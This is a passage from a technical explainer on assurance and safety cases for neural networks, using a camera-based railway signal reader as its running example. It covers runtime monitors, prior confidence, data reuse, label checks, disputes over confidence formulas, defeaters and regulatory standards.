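A robustness proof for moderate fog does not apply in thick fog. Some of the assumptions behind the signal reader's evidence can be checked while the train runs, and the operator can decide in advance how to respond if one fails.

| Assumption | What to monitor | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Fog is no thicker than in the verified images | Visibility along the line | Driver takes over |
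| Camera noise stays within the verified distance | Variation between images of a still scene | Replace the camera |
| The train runs the network that engineers verified | A digital fingerprint of the parameter file | Refuse to start |
| Night running is no more common than in the profile | Share of demands at night | Recalculate the bound |

Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, go further and calculate a level of confidence that changes while the system runs. Their example is the object detector in a self-parking car. They trace each hazard back to conditions that could cause it, such as rain, low light or high speed, and divide each condition into measurable ranges. Fog, for example, has five levels, from visibility above 1,610 metres to below 60. A Bayesian network, which is a diagram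 of how probabilities depend on one another, combines these conditions with evidence about the training data, the model and the tests. As sensor readings arrive, the network estimates how likely the detector is to work correctly and how uncertain that estimate is.

They also use simulated drives to learn the safe limits, and their example shows why an engineer has to check them. One rule allows fast driving in heavy rain if visibility is below about 2.6 kilometres but forbids it if the air is clearer. Two other rules conflict, because one allows a car to travel at 60 km/h in light rain and the other forbids it. A safety case should not rely on limits like these until someone has explained or corrected them.

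The monitor can make mistakes too. Suppose thick fog affects 1 image in 1,000 and the signal reader misreads a tenth of those images. Fog then contributes 10⁻⁴ to the pfd, half of the signal reader's p_req of 2 × 10⁻⁴. A monitor that recognises 95 per cent of foggy images, regardless of whether the network misreads them, reduces this to 5 × 10⁻⁶. If the monitor misses half of the images that the network misreads, the contribution is still 5 × 10⁻⁵, even if it recognises 95 per cent of foggy images overall. As with a backup channel, this could well happen when the monitor and the network use the same camera. A separate visibility sensor would make it less likely.

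## Reviewing the finished safety case

Suppose an assessor receives the signal reader's safety case, which claims with 95 per cent confidence that the network fails on at most 2 approaches in 10,000. The claim combines a prior confidence θ of 90 per cent that pfd is at most 10⁻⁴ with 7,471 failure-free approaches. The approaches alone would give only 78 per cent classical confidence. If θ were 50 per cent, the final confidence would fall to 68 per cent, so the assessor should first ask where the 90 per cent came from.

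### Where the prior confidence comes from

In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Holloway (2016) reviewed 12 methods for calculating confidence in a safety argument. They found no trustworthy source for the input figures. Many of the methods relied on expert judgement, but none gave substantial evidence that the experts' figures were good enough.

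An assessor can ask for the experts' track record. If the experts were 90 per cent sure of each of 20 earlier claims, about 18 should have turned out to be true. If only 14 did, the experts are probably overconfident, because well-calibrated experts would get 14 or fewer right only about 1 per cent of the time.

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) uses a variation of the Delphi method, in which experts usually make separate estimates, see each other's reasons and revise. The paper replaces the human experts with language models. This makes the estimates easier to reproduce, but reproducible estimates can still be wrong. Graydon and Holloway point out that a method that always reported medium confidence would be perfectly repeatable.

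The record of similar networks is better evidence, but it takes a lot of data. If 29 earlier networks from the same development process all had a pfd of at most 10⁻⁴, the assessor could be 95 per cent sure that at least 90 per cent of networks from that process meet the same limit. Showing this for a single network takes about 30,000 approaches without a failure, so all 29 would need almost 900,000. A large railway might collect that many in service, but a company building its first signal reader has no such record.

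θ depends only partly on the reliability of the verification tool. In the earlier breakdown of doubts, the assessor allowed 2 per cent for a faulty tool and a combined 8 per cent for wrong labels, a wrong profile and a mismatch between networks. A perfect tool would therefore raise θ only from 0.90 to 0.92.

The assessor also needs to know whether good robustness results indicate a low failure rate. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) recommends comparing how likely the evidence is when the claim is true with how likely it is when the claim is false. Suppose that 80 per cent of networks that meet the prior bound pass a robustness check, but so do 60 per cent of those that miss it. If a network passes, an initial confidence of 50 per cent that it meets the bound rises to only 57 per cent. If just 4 per cent of the networks that miss the bound passed,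 confidence would rise to 95 per cent.

To estimate these two percentages, engineers need networks with both robustness results and measured failure rates, including some that adversarial training made more robust but less accurate.

### Whether the same data count twice

Bayes' rule requires the prior to exclude the test results that will update it. Suppose the engineers based their 90 per cent prior partly on the network having passed the 7,471 approaches. Those approaches multiply the odds by about 2.1, so the engineers' confidence without them would have been about 81 per cent. Counting the approaches once raises that confidence to 90 per cent, and counting them again produces the claimed 95 per cent. The engineers would need another 7,471 clean approaches to justify 95 per cent.

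Double use of data can be hard to spot. Engineers may have used the test images to decide when to stop training, or to choose the size of the verified regions. In the cell method, they may build neighbourhoods around the test images and then count the central images again as operational tests. Two data sets can also overlap without sharing any files, if one contains the odd-numbered frames of a video and the other contains the even-numbered frames.

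The best evidence that no image was used for both development and acceptance testing is a register that lists the journey, date and every use of each image. Engineers should split the data by whole journeys and keep the acceptance images away from the developers. They should also record ε, θ and any floor before anyone sees the acceptance results. If the register shows that some images were used for both, the assessor can remove them from the test and recalculate the results.

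Methods for assessing confidence can have the same problem. Graydon and Holloway describe an experiment in which 31 master's students judged parts of safety arguments. The researchers used the students' answers both to set their method's parameters and to check its accuracy, so the check could not show how well the method would work on other arguments.

### Whether the verified changes occur in service

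A robustness proof supports θ only if the changes it covers resemble those that cause failures on the railway. Dong and colleagues treat all inputs within a cell as equally likely, but acknowledge that real variations such as lighting may follow a different distribution.

The engineers could point a camera at a signal from a parked train for a day and compare images taken a minute apart. They might find that nearly all the pairs differ by less than the verified distance on a dull afternoon, but hardly any do once the sun comes out. In that case the proof covers camera noise but not sunlight, and the safety case should not claim more.

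A second check uses the network's known failures. The engineers collect errors from earlier versions and from development tests on operational images, and look for the cause of each. If they examine 30 independent failures and all were caused by glare, branches or dirt rather than by small pixel changes of the verified kind, the assessor can be 95 per cent sure that such changes cause less than 10 per cent of failures. Eliminating those failures would lower the pfd by less than a tenth, so a proof that the changes are harmless provides little information about the total pfd.

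If neither check supports the robustness evidence, the assessor should remove it from the case and ask the engineers what θ would be without it. They may still be able to justify a value from the record of similar networks. Otherwise the case has to rely on operational testing alone, which requires about 15,000 clean approaches.

### Whether the labels are right

Each clean test result depends on someone knowing what the signal really showed. In Salako and Muhammad's vehicle monitor example, engineers determine the right answer by a rule fixed in advance and independent of the monitor's score. The railway could use the signalling system's record in the same way, provided its clock agrees with the camera's. A two-second difference could give the wrong label to an image taken just as the signal changed.

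When people label the images, the engineers can plant wrong answers in the log and count how many the labellers catch. If they catch all of 59 planted errors, the assessor can be 95 per cent sure that they catch at least 95 per cent of errors of that kind. If they catch only three quarters, some real failures will also go unnoticed, and a bound of 2 in 10,000 rises to about 2.7 in 10,000. The planted errors have to be about as hard to notice as real ones, so a bright green signal labelled red would be too obvious.

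A log with no disagreements between the network and the labels can be a reason for suspicion. Suppose labellers mislabel 1 image in 1,000, independently of the network. Even a perfect network would then disagree with the labels on about seven of 7,471 images, and the chance of no disagreements is less than 1 in 1,000. An assessor who sees none should ask whether the labellers could see the network's answers, and whether the engineers rechecked only the images on which the label and the network disagreed. Such rechecking corrects labels that made the network look worse than it is, but misses images on which both gave the same wrong answer. Having other people relabel a random sample, without seeing the earlier answers, would reveal some of these.

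### The dispute over numbers

Even when each piece of evidence is sound, people disagree about whether an assessor should calculate a single confidence figure for the whole argument. Graydon and Holloway reviewed 12 methods for calculating confidence, tried to find an implausible result for each, and succeeded for nine. For two of the other three, they had no worked example that they could reproduce.

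One of Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples uses a method that gives each claim a degree of support between 0 and 1. The method is applied to an argument that engineers have dealt with all of a system's hazards. Graydon and Holloway replaced the good evidence for one hazard with very weak evidence, then merged 19 of the other hazards into one without changing the system.

| Version of the argument | Calculated support for the top claim |
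|---|---|
| 21 hazards, good evidence for all | 0.801 |
| 21 hazards, very weak evidence for one | 0.765 |
| The same, with 19 hazards merged into one | 0.079 |

In the second version, the strong evidence for the other hazards hides the weak evidence for one. In the third, an acceptable argument becomes unacceptable when engineers count the hazards differently. Another method gave 89.5 per cent confidence in a system's safety when the assessor was 85 per cent sure the list of hazards was complete. When the assessor was only 0.1 per cent sure, confidence in safety was still 86.4 per cent.

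Graydon and Holloway object to relying on these methods to decide whether a critical system may enter service, because nobody has shown that the methods give trustworthy answers. They do not claim that probability theory is at fault. They also worry that a precise figure will make people trust an assessment more than it deserves. They suggest testing whether different analysts get similar results, whether different but equally good arguments for the same system get similar scores, and whether systems with high scores later have fewer accidents.

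Bloomfield and Rushby agree that careless use of numbers is dangerous. They cite the Challenger disaster, where engineers had serious doubts about seals in cold weather while managers relied on a numerical estimate that understated the risk. Words can also mislead. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion, people understood the phrase "fair chance" differently, which contributed to the invasion's failure.

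Their main reply to the counterexamples is that an assessor should calculate confidence only after judging the argument logically sound. An argument with very weak evidence for one hazard would fail that check, so the assessor would not calculate a score for it. They multiply confidence that the list of hazards is complete by confidence in the rest of the argument. If the assessor has 90 per cent confidence in the rest, the result is 76.5 per cent with 85 per cent confidence in the list, and 0.09 per cent with 0.1 per cent confidence in the list.

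This deals with the extreme cases, but most disagreements will concern claims that are neither clearly true nor clearly false. An assessor who is 80 per cent sure that the test images represent the line still has to decide whether that is enough to call the claim true. Avoiding known counterexamples is also weaker evidence than the studies Graydon and Holloway ask for.

#### Why averaging can mislead

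Bloomfield and Rushby use different formulas for different kinds of argument. When sub-claims divide a problem into separate parts, they take a weighted average of the confidence in each. For example, two equally weighted parts with confidences of 95 and 50 per cent average 72.5 per cent. If an engineer divides the first part into ten, each with 95 per cent confidence and the same weight as the second part, the average rises to 90.9 per cent.

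Bloomfield and Rushby call this example contrived, arguing that dividing a test campaign into ten smaller ones would lower the confidence in each. That is true of dividing evidence, but when a claim is divided, each part deserves at least as much confidence as the whole. Someone who is 95 per cent sure that the network is safe in all weather must be at least 95 per cent sure that it is safe in fog. A better remedy is to divide the weight along with the claim, which keeps the average at 72.5 per cent however many parts there are.

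Even then, an average does not suit every claim. If the top claim is that both parts hold, its probability cannot exceed the weaker part's 50 per cent. Averaging works well for the failure probability, which is an average over conditions weighted by how often each occurs.

#### Numbers inside the claim

The dispute only partly affects the signal reader's case. Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish probabilities that belong to the claim from confidence that an assessor later calculates for the whole argument. A bound on pfd belongs to the claim and has to be stated as a number. There is also a proof that the result of conservative Bayesian inference follows from its inputs, so most of Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples do not apply to it. However, their objection to untrustworthy inputs applies fully to θ.

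A rough figure for confidence in the argument can still be useful. Bloomfield and Rushby give a formula for what happens if the argument may be wrong:

R = P × R₁ + (1 − P) × R₂

P is the probability that the argument is correct, R₁ is the risk if it is, and R₂ is the risk if it is not. Suppose the signal reader's failure probability is 10⁻⁴ if the argument is correct and might be 10⁻² if it is not. With P = 0.95, the overall failure probability is about 6 × 10⁻⁴, three times the required bound of 2 × 10⁻⁴. The assessor would need to be 99 per cent sure of the argument to meet that bound. Improving the 10⁻⁴ estimate would hardly help, because most of the risk comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong. A backup that limits the damage if the argument fails might help more than another thousand tests.

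#### What happens with a language model

Barrett and colleagues tried to calculate confidence in a safety case for a language model. The top claim was that deploying the model would not pose an unacceptable cyber risk. They applied two formulas that Bloomfield and Rushby had proposed to a small part of the argument with seven components, far fewer than a full safety case has. One formula multiplies the confidences, and the other adds up the doubts. By either formula, 95 per cent confidence in the whole fragment required 99.3 per cent in each component, which they considered very hard to achieve.

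Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend these two formulas for general use, because the results are always low for a large argument and depend little on its structure. The other difficulty, which better formulas would not remove, is that the components include judgements about what attackers will do. The signal reader's case avoids this by counting failures on a random sample of approaches. A random sample of ordinary prompts would not represent an attacker's prompts, because attackers choose theirs to cause harm. Barrett and colleagues suggest that confidence might be easier to establish if the argument itself included a probabilistic target, but for misuse someone would first have to define the set of attacks the probability refers to.

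### Searching for reasons the argument might fail

*Assurance 2.0* (2020), also by Bloomfield and Rushby, bases confidence on a search for *defeaters*, reasons a claim or a step in the argument might be wrong. The safety case records each defeater and how the engineers dealt with it. In *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2022) argue that no single measurement can express confidence. An assessor should consider the positive case, the attempts to refute it and the doubts that remain.

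For each defeater, the engineers have to refute it, change the system or the argument to remove it, or show that the remaining risk is negligible. Bloomfield and Rushby ask that the finished argument be *indefeasible*, meaning that no credible new information would change the conclusion. This is hard to achieve for a neural network, because a few failures in service could change the conclusion about its probability of failure on demand. It is easier if the claim includes the assessor's confidence and the evidence that would lower it.

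*Credible Autonomy Safety Argumentation* (Kane, Black and Koopman, 2019) is a good place for assessors to start the search. It collects lessons from credible and faulty safety arguments, mainly for autonomous ground vehicles, and describes five common approaches. The table applies each approach to the signal reader and gives a defeater that an assessor might raise.

| Approach | Possible defeater for the signal reader |
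|---|---|
| The system conforms to a conventional safety standard | The standard covers the code, but errors come from the trained parameters |
| The system is proven in use | The record belongs to an earlier network or an easier line |
| The system passed field tests | The tests took place in summer |
| The system passed tests in simulation | Engineers corrected the network until it passed those particular scenes |
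| Formal verification proved a property | The proved property does not cover the usual causes of failure |

The developers are poorly placed to find these problems because they chose the assumptions. Barrett and colleagues recommend including outside reviewers whose explicit task is to find flaws. The signal reader's reviewers should include a driver who knows the line, since an expert on neural networks may not know that the low sun shines straight into the camera at one station every October.

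An assessor cannot judge the search for defeaters by how many it finds, because 200 trivial doubts are less useful than three serious ones. To test the search, the engineers could hide a few known flaws in a copy of the safety case and count how many the reviewers find, much as they plant wrong labels in the log.

### Other ways to combine the evidence

The University of York's AMLAS process (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) organises the safety case by stage of development and provides an argument pattern for each stage. The stages cover the scope of the assurance, safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. Engineers set requirements for both performance and robustness, and keep the verification data separate from the development data, which guards against one kind of double use.

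AMLAS is broader than the failure-rate argument, but it provides no formula for turning robustness results and test counts into a failure probability. Engineers can combine the two by using AMLAS for the overall case and conservative Bayesian inference for the pfd claim.

#### Checking whether an old guarantee still applies

In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) examine whether a guarantee still holds in a new environment. They use recorded runs of a system that steers by camera to build a simplified model in which each error has a range of possible probabilities instead of a single value. A program then calculates the highest probability of an unsafe run that those ranges allow.

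When the system moves to a new environment, new data are used to calculate the probability that its error rates still lie within the old ranges. The result is a statement such as "we are 90 per cent confident that the system is safe in at least 99 per cent of runs". If the environment has changed, the confidence level falls.

Suppose the model for the signal reader allows it to misread up to 2 per cent of signals in rain. On a new line, engineers test 200 rainy approaches and start from a uniform prior. If the reader misreads one signal, they can be 91 per cent confident that the true rate is within the 2 per cent limit. If it misreads three, they can be only 57 per cent confident, even though the observed rate of 1.5 per cent is below the limit.

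The guarantee applies only if all the ranges hold. If a model had ten ranges, each with an independent 91 per cent chance of holding, the chance that all of them hold would be about 40 per cent. A system may still be safe when confidence is low, for reasons outside the model. Peper and colleagues tested the method on a synthetic navigation task and a simulated car that climbs a hill, both much simpler than a railway. In these tests, the method reliably distinguished familiar conditions from changed ones.

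#### Proving what is easy and testing the rest

*ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) combines proofs, simulation tests and suppliers' guarantees in one tool. Its main example is a car that brakes automatically to keep its distance from the car in front. The braking car measures that distance with radar, a laser and a neural network that uses a camera, and takes the middle of the three values. The manufacturers guarantee the radar's accuracy if the car in front is wide enough, and the laser's if there is no rain or snow.

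When both guarantees apply, the middle value must be accurate whatever the camera network outputs. If the network's value is far too high or too low, the middle value comes from the radar or the laser. If the network's value lies between those two, it is also accurate. The engineers can therefore prove this part and use their tests for the remaining conditions.

The guarantees can greatly reduce the testing needed. Suppose they apply to 80 per cent of driving and the distance may be wrong in at most 1 case in 1,000 overall. The engineers then need to show a failure rate of at most 5 in 1,000 in the other 20 per cent, which takes 598 clean tests instead of 2,995. The proof also makes no assumption about the network, so it still holds after retraining. For both the car and a drone, Vin and colleagues report stronger guarantees than they got by testing the whole system with the same amount of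 computing.

The result depends on the suppliers' guarantees. If the guarantees fail in 1 case in 1,000, and the middle value is then wrong, this adds 8 × 10⁻⁴ to the overall failure rate and uses up most of the allowance. Simulated test results also apply only as far as the simulation resembles real driving. The tool records which evidence supports each guarantee, so an assessor can see which conclusions to withdraw if a supplier's figure is wrong.

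For the signal reader, this approach works best with a second source of information, such as a radio message from the signalling system. With a camera alone, there may be no conditions in which an engineer can prove the answer right without trusting the network.

### What standards and regulators ask for

For road vehicles, the main standards overlap. ISO 26262 covers hazards from malfunctioning electronics and software. ISO 21448 covers functions that work as designed but are not good enough for the situation, and calls for verification and validation before operation as well as measures during it. ISO/PAS 8800 extends both to AI and, as Salako and Muhammad described it in August 2026, offers a framework and guidance for building convincing safety claims. It is a publicly available specification, which has less standing than a full ISO standard. UL 4600, an American standard, gives a structure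 for examining the evidence behind an autonomous product's safety claims. Neither ISO/PAS 8800 nor UL 4600 sets a failure rate that every network must meet, so the engineers still have to derive p_req themselves.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) goes into more detail on neural networks. According to Christensen and colleagues, EASA asks in its concept paper for numerical bounds on how well a network generalises to new inputs, verification against a formal specification, and evidence that the network is stable and robust throughout its intended operating conditions, including rare ones. It does not accept statistical testing alone.

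A low pfd would therefore not satisfy EASA by itself, since the network could still fail every time in one rare combination of fog and low sun. An applicant would need separate evidence for such conditions, or would have to rule out using the network in them.

In August 2026, Christensen and colleagues still described the EASA paper and its American counterpart as initial guidance, and AS6983, the aviation industry's own standard for machine learning, as forthcoming. Researchers had shown that some machine-learning systems, such as a runway-sign classifier, can fit conventional aviation processes up to level C. At the more critical levels, A and B, conventional verification is not enough, and applicants need methods designed for AI.

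A system shown to fit a process may still not be approved. There is no well-known example of a regulator accepting a safety case that combines robustness proofs and operational tests to establish a neural network's failure rate. An applicant should therefore ask the authority early whether it would accept a prior confidence and what evidence it would want. If the authority refuses, the engineers can still plan for the 15,000 clean approaches that the signal reader needs without a prior.
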